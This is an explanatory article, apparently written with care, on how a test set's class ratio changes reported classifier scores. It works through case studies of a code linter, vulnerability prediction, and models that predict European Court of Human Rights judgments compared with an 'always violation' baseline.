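# Matching a test set to the real class ratio in binary classification, and what it does to reported accuracy

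## How the class ratio of a test set changes the reported scores

A binary classifier is a rule for sorting items into two classes, now usually learned by a computer from examples. A spam filter separates spam from ordinary email, a screening test separates patients who are probably ill from those who are probably well, and researchers have trained programs to sort court cases by whether a right was violated. Developers measure how well a classifier works by running it on a test set, a collection of items kept out of training whose true class they know, and counting how often its labels are correct.

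Whoever builds a test set must decide how many items of each class to include. The class of interest, such as spam, illness or a violation, is called the positive class, and its share of a population or data set is the base rate (for court cases, the violation rate). The real base rate is the share of positives among the items the classifier will be used on, and it is often far from one half.

Developers often train on a balanced set, which has equal numbers of both classes. This makes sense because an algorithm that minimises its errors on a training set with one positive in a thousand can do very well by never predicting a positive. Many developers also test on a balanced set, while others prefer a realistic test set, whose class ratio matches the one they expect in use. The same classifier can have a correctly calculated precision of 89% on the balanced set and 14% on the realistic one.

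### The four outcomes

A classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, which gives a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix.

| | Classifier's label: positive | Classifier's label: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Item is positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Item is negative | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Some scores use the rows of the confusion matrix separately. The true positive rate, also called recall or, in medicine, sensitivity, is the share of positive items that the classifier labels positive, TP / (TP + FN). The true negative rate, called specificity in medicine, is the share of negative items that it labels negative, TN / (TN + FP). The false positive rate is the share of negative items that it labels positive, so it equals one minus the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

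Other scores pool the two rows, so the number of items in each row matters:

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, (TP + TN) divided by the total.
- Precision is the share of items labelled positive that are positive, TP / (TP + FP). At a precision of 14%, 86 of every 100 alarms are false.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out at 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). True negatives do not enter it.
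- The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true and the predicted labels, (TP × TN − FP × FN) divided by the square root of (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN). It runs from −1 to 1, and labels that have nothing to do with the truth get about 0.

Most classifiers give each item a score and label it positive if the score passes a threshold. Two measures need no threshold and depend only on how the scores rank the items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the base rate.

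If a model's outputs are meant to be probabilities, calibration matters as well. Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the items with a predicted probability of 30% turn out positive. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) presents three constructed sets of predictions with an identical AUROC of 0.825, of which one is well calibrated, one underconfident and one overconfident. A change in the class ratio also disturbs calibration, though developers can correct the predicted probabilities for it.

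The last term to define is the majority baseline, which always predicts the more common class. It needs no learning, but it is surprisingly hard to beat on accuracy.

### One classifier at three base rates

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.90. Write π for the base rate of the test set. A fraction π of the items is positive and the classifier catches TPR of them; a fraction 1 − π is negative and it clears TNR of them. Hence

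accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)]

For a test set of 10,000 items the results are as follows.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,000 | 160 | 7,200 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 40 | 1,800 |
| False positives | 500 | 980 | 100 |
| True negatives | 4,500 | 8,820 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.8% | 81.0% |
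| Accuracy of the majority baseline | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 14.0% | 98.6% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy changes rather little here because it is a weighted mean of the two rates, TPR and TNR, and so must stay between 0.80 and 0.90. Guesné, Hanser, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, point out that accuracy is a linear function of the base rate, with slope TPR − TNR, and that balanced accuracy is its value at a base rate of 50%. A classifier with equal TPR and TNR would have the same accuracy at every class ratio.

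Precision changes far more, which is easiest to see in odds. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that a test item is positive multiplied by TPR / (1 − TNR), which for this classifier is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. At a 50% base rate, the odds of a positive item are 1:1, so the odds of a correct alarm are 8:1, a precision of 89%. At a 2% base rate, the odds of a positive item are 1:49, so the odds of a correct alarm are 8:49, a precision of only 14%. Baygin and colleagues use the same TPR and TNR at base rates as low as 0.1%, where precision is 0.8%.

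At a base rate of 2%, the classifier's accuracy is 89.8%, more than eight points below the 98% that the majority baseline gets by labelling every case negative. Compared with that baseline, the classifier gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so it is more accurate only if true positives outnumber false positives, which means a precision above 50%. Similarly, it is more accurate than labelling every case positive only if true negatives outnumber false negatives. This classifier meets both conditions only at base rates between about 11% and 82%.

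Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, report encountering several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than the majority baseline. They also cite a survey in which 201 of 517 papers on imbalanced classification used accuracy as a measure. A classifier that is less accurate than the baseline may still be useful. At the 2% base rate, the example classifier flags 1,140 items, including 160 of the 200 positives, so a person who checks those items finds positives seven times as often as one who checks items at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how much time or money each check takes.

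### What stays fixed, and on what condition

Prior shift is a change in the class ratio while the distribution of items within each class stays the same. It does not affect the true positive rate or the true negative rate, since each concerns only one class, so it does not affect their average, balanced accuracy, either. AUROC also stays the same because it is based on comparing a random positive item with a random negative item, regardless of how many of each the test set contains. Accuracy, precision, F1, average precision and the Matthews correlation all change.

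Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the difference for rankings with artificial scores for 100 positive and 100 negative items. They then repeat every negative 99 times, which lowers the base rate from 50% to 1% and leaves the distribution within each class untouched. AUROC is 0.866 both times. Average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is, if anything, further above chance, because a random ranking would score about 0.01 on the second set and about 0.5 on the first. (With real data, a tester who discards random negatives will see AUROC wobble a little; *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the invariance is exact only for an ideal reweighting.)

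The Matthews correlation can fall even when a model improves on both classes, despite its reputation for coping with unequal classes. In a hypothetical example from Guesné and colleagues, a chemist restricts a model to the compounds it suits. Its true positive rate rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and its true negative rate from 0.85 to 0.89, but its Matthews correlation drops from 0.520 to 0.377 because the restriction also raises the share of positives from 60% to 90%.

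The class ratio can even change which of two classifiers scores higher. A more cautious classifier than the one in the table, with a true positive rate of 0.50 and a true negative rate of 0.99, has a lower F1 on a balanced set (0.66 against 0.84) but a higher F1 at a 2% base rate (0.50 against 0.24). Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that such reversals also occur for the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision, and warn that a researcher could pick a class ratio at which a favoured method scores higher.

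This holds only if the items within each class stay the same, which is a hard condition to meet. Hard negatives, which closely resemble positive items, produce most of the false alarms, so the same classifier gets a higher true negative rate on a test set where they make up a smaller share of the negatives. Positive items also vary in difficulty.

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with cold symptoms. In one study, which compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 97% each. In a second study, of the general population, where mild infections and similar-looking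 conditions occur, the rates are 72% and 92%. At a real base rate of 10%, precision would be 78% with the first study's rates and 50% with the second's. The difference comes entirely from who was in each class.

### MLinter: precision of 0.979 and 0.043

A study of coding rules provides a real demonstration at scale. A linter is a program that warns developers when a line of code breaks a convention. For example, one rule of ESLint, a popular linter for JavaScript, flags comparisons that use two equals signs instead of three. Many companies have their own conventions that no linter covers, and writing a new linter rule takes expertise. In *MLinter*, Latappy, Perez and colleagues (2023) asked whether a classifier could learn such a convention from a handful of examples.

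They used existing ESLint rules as a stand-in because ESLint could supply the correct answers. They ran ESLint on 550 popular JavaScript projects, with more than 33 million lines of code, and found almost 13 million violations of 38 rules. For each rule, they trained versions of CodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on source code, to label single lines as compliant or not. The training sets had 10, 100 or 1,000 lines and were always half violations and half compliant lines. The compliant half consisted of repaired violations, ordinary compliant lines, or both. They repeated the training 100 times for each combination of rule, size and mixture, which produced 34,200 classifiers.

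The researchers then tested each classifier in two ways. For the balanced validation, they sampled fresh lines in the same number and proportions as in training. For the realistic validation, they sampled five source files, each with at least one violation of the rule, and used the classifier to label every line of up to about 115 characters.

In the balanced validation, median precision was 0.979 and median recall was 1. In the realistic validation, recall was still 0.929 and accuracy 0.887, but median precision was 0.043. Increasing the training data to 1,000 lines raised median precision only modestly, to 0.995 in the balanced validation and 0.133 in the realistic one. Latappy and colleagues had set 0.8 as the minimum precision that developers would accept.

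The three realistic medians allow a rough estimate of the base rate. A precision of 0.043 means 0.957 / 0.043, or about 22, false positives for each true positive. With a recall of 0.929, true positives make up 0.929π of all lines, false positives about 20.7π and missed violations about 0.07π. An accuracy of 0.887 means that errors make up 0.113 of all lines. So 20.7π + 0.07π = 0.113, and π is about 0.0054, roughly half a percent. Medians taken over thousands of classifiers need not fit together in one table, so this is no more than an estimate, but it agrees with the finding that 35 of the 38 rules had fewer than one violation per hundred lines in the full collection. It also means that a majority baseline would have scored about 99.5% in accuracy, well above the 88.7% of the median classifier. (*MetaLint* (2025), a later project on detecting such violations with language models, closes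 off that route by giving no credit for the answer "no violation", so that a model which never reports one scores zero.)

The class ratio seems to explain only part of the collapse in precision. Latappy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small training sets and the rarity of violations, but the medians also imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% in the balanced validation to about 11% in the realistic one. If the rate had stayed at 2%, a base rate of 0.5% would have lowered precision from 98% to about 20%. The remaining fall, from 20% to 4%, comes from the classifiers raising false alarms more often on ordinary files than on the negatives in the balanced sets. This probably happened because whole files contain many kinds of lines that a small sample misses, and because some of the classifiers had seen only repaired violations as compliant examples in training.

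Even the realistic set had a higher base rate than a whole codebase would. The researchers chose only files with at least one violation so that they could compute recall, but this left out all the clean files, in which every alarm is false. Precision would probably be lower on a whole codebase.

Prior shift alone cannot change AUROC, so AUROC gives a cleaner check on whether the negatives changed. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates classifiers that flag software changes ("commits") that introduce a vulnerability. Earlier test sets contained only commits that introduced a vulnerability and commits that fixed one. On such a set from the Linux kernel, seven methods averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.805. On a set with all kinds of commits, where 922 of 157,961 introduced a vulnerability,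 the same trained models averaged 0.017. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the imbalance. Imbalance must account for much of it, but average AUROC also fell, from 0.853 to 0.681. The models had never trained on the ordinary commits that made up nearly all the negatives in the new set, and they ranked many of these above commits that did introduce a vulnerability.

### Three ways to build a test set

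The simplest choice is to balance the classes. When the error rates on the two classes matter equally, a balanced set makes the best use of a limited labelling budget. With 1,000 positives in a set of 2,000 items, a true positive rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Balancing also makes comparisons between methods fairer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) uses a balanced set for its main comparison to separate the quality of a model from the frequency of vulnerable code, then adds an imbalanced test that is closer to real use. The risk is that readers take precision on the balanced set as a forecast of precision in real use.

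Alternatively, the builder can sample the test set at the real ratio, ideally by taking items as they come. Precision, F1 and accuracy then mean what a user would take them to mean, and hard negatives appear in their natural proportion with no special effort. Training can still follow another ratio. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) makes its training set more balanced but leaves its test set imbalanced. Brabec and Machlica likewise accept removing negatives for training but reject it for testing. The drawback of sampling at the real ratio is that it requires more labels when positives are rare. At a 2% base rate, 2,000 items contain 40 positives, and the standard error of the true positive rate grows to about 6 percentage points. Brabec and Machlica note that for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the builder would need some 10,000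 labelled healthy people for every patient.

The remaining way is to over-sample the rare class and correct the scores afterwards. The builder collects as many positives as possible, measures the two rates, and puts the real base rate into the formula for precision. Reweighting the counts gives the same result. The balanced column of the table above has 4,000 true positives and 500 false positives. Moving to a 2% base rate means multiplying the true positives by 0.02 / 0.50 and the false positives by 0.98 / 0.50. That gives 160 and 980, and a precision of 14%, as in the 2% column. Brabec and colleagues recommend this over discarding items until the ratio is right, though some defend resampling. The same test set can then be used for any base rate, which helps when the real one is unknown or varies from place to place.

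Corrected precision can still be inaccurate when positives are rare, because it then depends heavily on the false positive rate, and a small false positive rate is hard to measure. Brabec and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in the corrected precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A tiny absolute error can therefore matter a lot if the rate itself is small. They give the example of 10,000 negatives and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means ten false alarms. If the true positive rate is 0.60 and the real base rate is 0.1%, ten false alarms imply a precision of 38%, while five would imply 55% and fifteen 29%.

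More labels would reduce that error, but they would not help if the over-sampled positives or the negatives chosen for convenience differ from those the classifier meets in use, as in the hospital study of bacterial infection. The corrected precision in that study was 78%, calculated with the right base rate and formula, but only half of the test's positive results were correct in use.

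## Predicting human rights judgments: balanced training, realistic test sets and a baseline that won

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which had 47 member states at the time of the studies described here. Each right has its own numbered Article (Article 2 protects life, Article 6 the right to a fair trial), and the Court rules on each Article separately. Its judgments are public and mostly follow one layout, which makes them convenient for researchers who want to predict outcomes from text. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) calls such prediction "a challenging and well-studied academic task".

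Most judgments of the European Court of Human Rights find a violation (about 91% under Article 6), so a model can be right most of the time by always predicting one. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) trained one model for each of twelve Articles and tested it on a set with the same violation rate as past judgments. The models were right in 68.83% of cases, while a baseline that always predicted the more common past outcome for each Article was right in 86.68%. O'Sullivan and Beel believed theirs was the first realistic test set for this court, though Chalkidis and colleagues had published results at a realistic ratio some months earlier.

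### How they built the sets

O'Sullivan and Beel obtained 14,071 judgments through a legal search company and kept the 9,703 that had the standard sections, as earlier researchers had done. They grouped the judgments by Article and, within each group, labelled a judgment "violation" if the Court found at least one violation of that Article and "non-violation" if it found none. A judgment that dealt with several Articles went into several groups, sometimes with different labels.

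The next step was to divide each group into a training set and a test set. According to *Using Machine Learning to Predict Judicial Decisions* (O'Sullivan, 2019), the dissertation behind the paper, the test set had to contain at least 10% of each label and match the past ratio of violations to non-violations, and the training set had to be balanced and as large as possible.

Article 6 had 3,912 violations and 560 non-violations. The test set contained 10% of the non-violations, or 56, and 539 violations to match the past ratio of about 9.6 to 1. The training set contained the other 504 non-violations and an equal number of violations. Neither set used the remaining 2,869 violations.

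| Article | Right | Training, each class | Test: violations | Test: non-violations | Violation rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Life | 76 | 58 | 8 | 87.9% |
| 3 | Freedom from torture | 245 | 175 | 27 | 86.6% |
| 5 | Liberty and security | 166 | 168 | 18 | 90.3% |
| 6 | Fair trial | 504 | 539 | 56 | 90.6% |
| 7 | No punishment without law | 32 | 4 | 5 | 44.4% |
| 8 | Private and family life | 271 | 93 | 30 | 75.6% |
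| 9 | Thought, conscience and religion | 20 | 5 | 2 | 71.4% |
| 10 | Expression | 128 | 45 | 14 | 76.3% |
| 11 | Assembly and association | 23 | 14 | 3 | 82.4% |
| 13 | Effective remedy | 101 | 138 | 11 | 92.6% |
| 14 | Freedom from discrimination | 182 | 20 | 20 | 50.0% |
| 18 | Limits on restricting rights | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| All | | 1,761 | 1,260 | 196 | 86.5% |

O'Sullivan balanced the training sets to keep the models from favouring one outcome and to make the training results comparable with those of earlier studies, which had also balanced theirs.

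The test sets are realistic in a limited sense, because O'Sullivan took the class ratio from all judgments but the test cases only from judgments with the standard sections. For Article 6, the violation rate is 87.5% among judgments with those sections and 90.6% in the test set. This mismatch is harmless if violations and non-violations are each as easy to recognise in judgments with the standard sections as in those without. Even if they are not, using the 87.5% rate would only have raised the Article 6 model's accuracy from 67.7% to 68.1%.

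Ignoring the order of the judgments is a bigger departure from real use. O'Sullivan shuffled the judgments before dividing them, so a model could train on a judgment from 2015 and be tested on one from 2005. O'Sullivan and Beel describe a stricter design from a project on the US Supreme Court. Its researchers trained their model before the 2002 term began and then predicted the cases as they came up, so their test had the real class ratio and order of events without any sampling.

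O'Sullivan and Beel gave the models the sections on procedure and facts. They left out the Court's legal reasoning and verdict, which would have revealed the outcome. They turned the text into numbers in several ways, such as counting common word sequences or averaging numerical representations of the words. With two representation lengths and ten versions of the text, this produced 90 sets of features for each Article. For each set, the program auto-sklearn searched among 15 learning algorithms. O'Sullivan and Beel chose the combination of features and algorithm with the best accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. They retrained that one model on the full training set and ran it on the test set.

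### The result, case by case

The dissertation reports accuracy, precision and recall for every Article, which is enough to recover the number of errors of each kind.

| Article | Violations missed | Non-violations recognised | Model accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 of 58 | 8 of 8 | 80.3% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 46 of 175 | 20 of 27 | 73.8% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 54 of 168 | 12 of 18 | 67.7% | 90.3% |
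| 6 | 180 of 539 | 44 of 56 | 67.7% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 32 of 93 | 26 of 30 | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 29 of 45 | 11 of 14 | 45.8% | 76.3% |
| 11 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 3 | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| 13 | 37 of 138 | 5 of 11 | 71.1% | 92.6% |
| 14 | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| All | 403 of 1,260 | 145 of 196 | 68.8% | 86.7% |

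The overall accuracies are averages weighted by the number of test cases, so each is the share of all 1,456 cases that the method got right. The baseline predicts "non-violation" for Articles 7 and 18, where that was the more common outcome, and gets 5 and 2 cases right. For the other ten Articles it predicts "violation" and gets 1,255 right. In total, the baseline gets 1,262 cases right, or 86.68%, as reported, while the models got 1,002 right.

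O'Sullivan and Beel describe the baseline's accuracy as "29.7% higher" than that of the models. This does not follow from their own figures. The difference between 86.68% and 68.83% is 17.9 percentage points, and the baseline's accuracy is about 26% higher in relative terms. (A model accuracy of 66.83% would give exactly 29.7%, so someone may have mistyped a digit. The case counts confirm the 68.8%.)

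For ten of the Articles, the baseline predicts a violation in every case, whatever the evidence, and O'Sullivan rejects it for that reason. Its balanced accuracy is 50% for every Article. The models, taken together, correctly identified 68% of violations and 74% of non-violations, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. They had clearly learned something, but not enough to beat the baseline on accuracy at these violation rates.

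### When a model beats "always violation"

Like any classifier compared with labelling every case positive, a model beats "always violation" on accuracy only if its true negatives outnumber its false negatives. Here, it must recognise more non-violations than it misses violations. With π as the violation rate, the condition is

(1 − π) × TNR > π × (1 − TPR)

or, after dividing both sides by (1 − π) × (1 − TPR),

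TNR / (1 − TPR) > π / (1 − π).

The right-hand side is the odds of a violation. The left-hand side depends only on the model, and under prior shift it stays the same at every class ratio.

The Article 6 model correctly classifies 44 of the 56 non-violations (a TNR of 0.786) and misses 180 of the 539 violations (a miss rate of 0.334). The TNR is 2.35 times the miss rate, so the model beats "always violation" only if violations outnumber non-violations by less than 2.35 to 1, or make up less than about 70% of cases. In the test set, the ratio is 9.6 to 1. On a balanced test set, O'Sullivan and Beel could have reported an accuracy of 72.6% for the same model, against the baseline's 50%. For the twelve models pooled, the break-even violation rate is also about 70%.

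The condition is hard to meet when the violation rate is high. The Article 2 model recognised all eight non-violations in its test set but missed 13 violations, so it still had lower accuracy than the baseline. For Article 6, even a model with a perfect TNR would need to miss fewer than 56 of the 539 violations, which means a TPR of almost 90%. The baseline came out ahead on every Article except 7, 14 and 18, where violations made up half of the test cases or fewer. Two of these three test sets had only nine and three cases, so only Article 14 offers much evidence that a model beat the baseline.

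If a model recognises both classes equally well, it beats "always violation" only when the violation rate is below its accuracy. So whether an accuracy is good depends on where the model is used. O'Sullivan cites a later study of the US Supreme Court whose model was right in 70% of cases, compared with 65% for a baseline that predicted the most frequent outcome of the previous ten years. The model was barely more accurate than the human rights models, but its baseline was more than 20 points lower than theirs.

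The condition applies to the labels a model gives at a fixed threshold. A developer can move the threshold after balanced training so that the model predicts "violation" more readily, but O'Sullivan and Beel tested the labels without this adjustment.

The class ratio also complicates O'Sullivan's comparison of cross-validation and test accuracy. Cross-validation used the balanced training set, while the test set was mostly violations. O'Sullivan treats the gap between the two accuracies as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned peculiarities of its training cases that do not carry over to new ones. For Article 2, accuracy fell from 85.5% in cross-validation to 80.3% on the test set, but balanced accuracy on the test set was 88.8%, higher than in cross-validation. For Article 8, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 70.7%, but balanced accuracy on the test set was 76.1%. In both cases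 the model was better at recognising non-violations than violations, and the test set had few non-violations, so the change in class ratio is enough to explain the whole fall in accuracy.

Overfitting remains a good explanation for some of the others. The Article 13 model fell from 81.7% in cross-validation to a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, and the Article 10 model from 72.3% to 57.1%. O'Sullivan suspects the learning algorithm used for both, and selecting the best of 90 feature sets must also have inflated the cross-validation figures somewhat. O'Sullivan does see the problem with comparing the two kinds of accuracy, and the dissertation illustrates it with a hypothetical model that recognises all non-violations and half of the violations. This model would score 75% on a balanced set and less on a set with more violations. At the Article 6 ratio, it would score about 55%.

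### Were the earlier studies tested unrealistically?

O'Sullivan and Beel argue that previous work on this court gave no realistic estimate of accuracy. They mainly criticize two studies, and their criticism of both is largely right.

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) reported an average accuracy of 79% across Articles 3, 6 and 8. For each Article, they used all the cases in the smaller class and an equal number chosen at random from the larger one, for totals of 250, 80 and 254 cases respectively. They compared their results with the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. O'Sullivan and Beel object that the study used balanced data and had no separate test set.

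The lack of a separate test set seems the less serious fault. Aletras and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, so they tested each case with a model that had not trained on it. They also tuned their classifier's one adjustable setting on cases from a different Article. The 79% figure is still somewhat optimistic because it is the best average among the eight kinds of text features they compared, but the next best was 78%.

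The balance matters more. Their best set of features had an accuracy of 84% for Article 6, 75% for Article 3 and 78% for Article 8. If the models recognised violations and non-violations equally well, then at the violation rates in O'Sullivan and Beel's test sets they would be less accurate than always predicting "violation" by about 7 points for Article 6 and 12 for Article 3, and more accurate by 2 for Article 8. The average accuracy of 79%, against a baseline of 50%, may well reflect real patterns in the text, but it does not mean that the models would predict future judgments better than always answering "violation".

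O'Sullivan and Beel also find it peculiar that Aletras and colleagues had only 80 cases for Article 6, the Article that the Court deals with most. The size of a balanced set depends on the smaller class, which here had 40 cases, and an Article with thousands of violations could still have very few non-violations. But O'Sullivan found 560 non-violations for Article 6 in judgments with the same standard sections. Three more years of judgments can hardly explain a fourteenfold difference, so the suspicion that the earlier collection was incomplete looks justified.

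The other target is *Judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling covered nine Articles with more cases. They balanced the data by randomly removing cases from the larger class, then tested their models on the removed cases. Article 2 had 469 violations and 71 non-violations, excluding judgments with both outcomes. The balanced set contained all 71 non-violations and 71 of the violations, and the other 398 violations formed the test set. O'Sullivan and Beel point out that such a test set has only one class. That class was violations for eight Articles and non-violations for Article 14.

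Accuracy on a test set that contains only violations is the true positive rate. A model that always predicts "violation" would score 100%, and being good at recognising non-violations does not raise a model's score. Medvedeva and colleagues explained that a model could look worse on this test set simply because it had learned to predict non-violations better, and they acknowledged that ignoring the real distribution would lower accuracy in practice.

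Medvedeva and colleagues' cross-validation did include both classes, and they published the counts for Article 6. Their model recognised 346 of 458 violations and 397 of 458 non-violations, giving a TPR of 0.755 and a TNR of 0.867. Both rates are higher than those of O'Sullivan and Beel's Article 6 model. The break-even violation rate is 78%. At a violation rate of 90.6%, accuracy would be about 77%, still well below the baseline. The two models' rates are not strictly comparable, because Medvedeva and colleagues left out judgments that found both a violation and a non-violation of the same Article. O'Sullivan and Beel counted these as violations, and mixed cases are probably harder to classify.

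The same group later tested the effect of time, which shuffled test sets don't measure. When they trained on older cases and predicted newer ones, average accuracy on balanced data fell to between 58% and 68%. O'Sullivan and Beel's realistic test set might therefore still be too easy.

### Fifty-six non-violations

Matching the class ratio left O'Sullivan and Beel with less training data. Non-violations were scarce, and each one placed in the test set was unavailable for training. Because the training set was balanced, it also lost a violation each time. The 10% rule gave priority to the training set.

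As a result, the true negative rates are very uncertain. For Article 6, the model correctly classified 44 of 56 non-violations, or 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 87% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). For Article 2, it correctly classified all eight, but the interval is 68% to 100%. For Article 13, it correctly classified 5 of 11, with an interval of 21% to 72%, so it could be fairly good at identifying non-violations or worse than a coin toss. The true positive rates are much more certain, with an interval of 63% to 70% for Article 6.

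Even allowing for this uncertainty, the models do worse than the baseline at these violation rates. If the Article 6 model had recognised all 56 non-violations, its accuracy would have risen only to 69.7%. The uncertainty does matter when applying the models' true positive and true negative rates to a population with a different share of violations. If half the cases were violations, the Article 6 model's precision would be about 76%, but the interval for the true negative rate alone allows anything from 66% to 84%.

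Setting aside more non-violations for testing would have helped a little. Using 112 in the Article 6 test set instead of 56 would have reduced the standard error of the true negative rate from 5.5 to 3.9 percentage points, but it would also have shrunk the training set from 1,008 cases to 896. Whether this would have been worthwhile depends on how much worse the model would have performed with the smaller training set.

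It would have been better to measure the two rates on as many cases as possible and correct for the class ratio afterwards. Cross-validation over all 560 non-violations would test each of them once and reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points, if the rate stayed similar. The 2,869 unused violations could have been used to measure the true positive rate. Feature selection would have to be repeated inside each fold to keep the held-out cases from influencing the choice of model, and with 90 feature sets per Article this would have taken far more computing time.

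O'Sullivan could not recover the rates for each class from the cross-validation because auto-sklearn was set up to return only average accuracies. This is unfortunate because the folds contained 504 non-violations for Article 6, nine times as many as the test set.

### What a precision of 97% means at a violation rate of 91%

O'Sullivan and Beel are somewhat reassured by the models' precision, which exceeded 90% for seven of the twelve Articles. They write that high precision means the models "tend not to miss-classify non-violations as violations".

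This reading is mistaken, because precision also depends on how common violations are. Labelling randomly chosen Article 6 cases as violations would give a precision of about 91%. The model's precision was 96.8%, only about six percentage points better than chance. O'Sullivan and Beel's description fits a low false positive rate, but for Article 6 this rate was 12 of 56, or 21%.

Article 13 is the clearest counterexample. Its model had a precision of 94.4%, but random guessing would have had a precision of 92.6%, and the model labelled 6 of the 11 non-violations as violations.

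A similar problem affects their remark that the errors are mainly missed violations. For Article 6, the model missed 180 violations and produced 12 false positives, a ratio of 15 to 1, but the test set also contained 9.6 times as many violations as non-violations. The model missed 33% of violations and mislabelled 21% of non-violations. At those rates, a balanced test set would have shown only about 1.6 missed violations for every false positive.

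The Article 6 model's "non-violation" predictions were unreliable. It made 224 of them, and 44 (20%) were correct. A lawyer who relied on these predictions to tell clients to drop their cases would give bad advice about four times out of five.

### Could the models still put cases in order?

O'Sullivan and Beel argue that the models could still be useful even though the baseline beat them. The Court has a large backlog and could use a model to decide which cases to hear first, as Aletras and colleagues had also proposed. The baseline can't help with this because it gives the same prediction for every case under an Article. The models' predictions vary between cases, so the Court could use them to hear likely violations first, even if the predictions are often wrong.

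The reply is right in principle. To order a queue, a model only has to tend to rank violations ahead of non-violations, and it can do that even if its accuracy is lower than the baseline's.

The Article 6 test set can be used to estimate how much the predictions would help the Court hear violations sooner. Suppose the Court hears the 371 predicted violations first and then the 224 predicted non-violations, with each group in random order. The first group contains 359 violations, compared with about 336 in a random selection of 371 cases. Compared with a fully random queue, the average violation moves from position 298 to 285, and the average non-violation from 298 to 420.

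So applicants with a valid complaint would wait about 4% less on average. Even a perfect model would bring the average violation only to position 270, because there are so few non-violations to overtake. The Article 6 model achieves 45% of this small possible gain. The gain is also unevenly spread, since 180 violations go into the second group, where their average position is about 484. O'Sullivan and Beel acknowledge this problem but conclude that the order would be better overall. On these figures it would be slightly better, but the applicants in those 180 cases would wait longer on average.

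A fairer test of the proposal would use the models' scores instead of their labels, since scores can also order the cases within each group. AUROC would then measure how well the scores order the cases, whatever the class ratio. O'Sullivan and Beel report accuracy, precision and recall, which all depend on the threshold.

The models would also be hard to use on pending cases, because their input is the statement of facts from the Court's finished judgment. O'Sullivan concedes that someone would have to draft that statement before a model could make a prediction, and suggests training on the original applications instead, but these are not public. Aletras and colleagues, who also had to rely on published judgments, add that the Court may write its account of the facts to fit the outcome it prefers. If so, the rates measured on judgments would be too high for pending cases.

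The benefit also depends on the class ratio. If predicted violations go first and each group is in random order, the average violation moves forward by (TPR + TNR − 1) times half the number of non-violations in the queue. For Article 6 that is 0.45 × 28, or about 13 places. The same rates would move violations much further forward in a queue made up mostly of non-violations. The Court's backlog may be closer to that, because it consists of applications, most of which never reach a judgment.

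## Which violation rate is the real one? Applications, pending cases and judgments at one court

In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 91% of the judgments in which it decided that question. But fewer than one in five of the applications it dealt with that year reached a judgment, so at most 18% of those applications ended with a violation. Both figures are correct, and a developer who wants a realistic test set for this court has to choose one of them or a rate in between. The choice depends on who will use the classifier and when, because the mix of cases and the available documents change as an application moves through the Court.

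### From application to judgment

Court staff first turn away incomplete or late files, about 8,300 in 2025. The remaining applications, 31,800 that year, go to a judge or a panel of judges. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), 22,750 of these looked likely to be inadmissible, and a single judge normally handles such cases. An application is inadmissible if it fails a condition for a full examination, such as having gone through the national courts first, or if the complaint is plainly unfounded.

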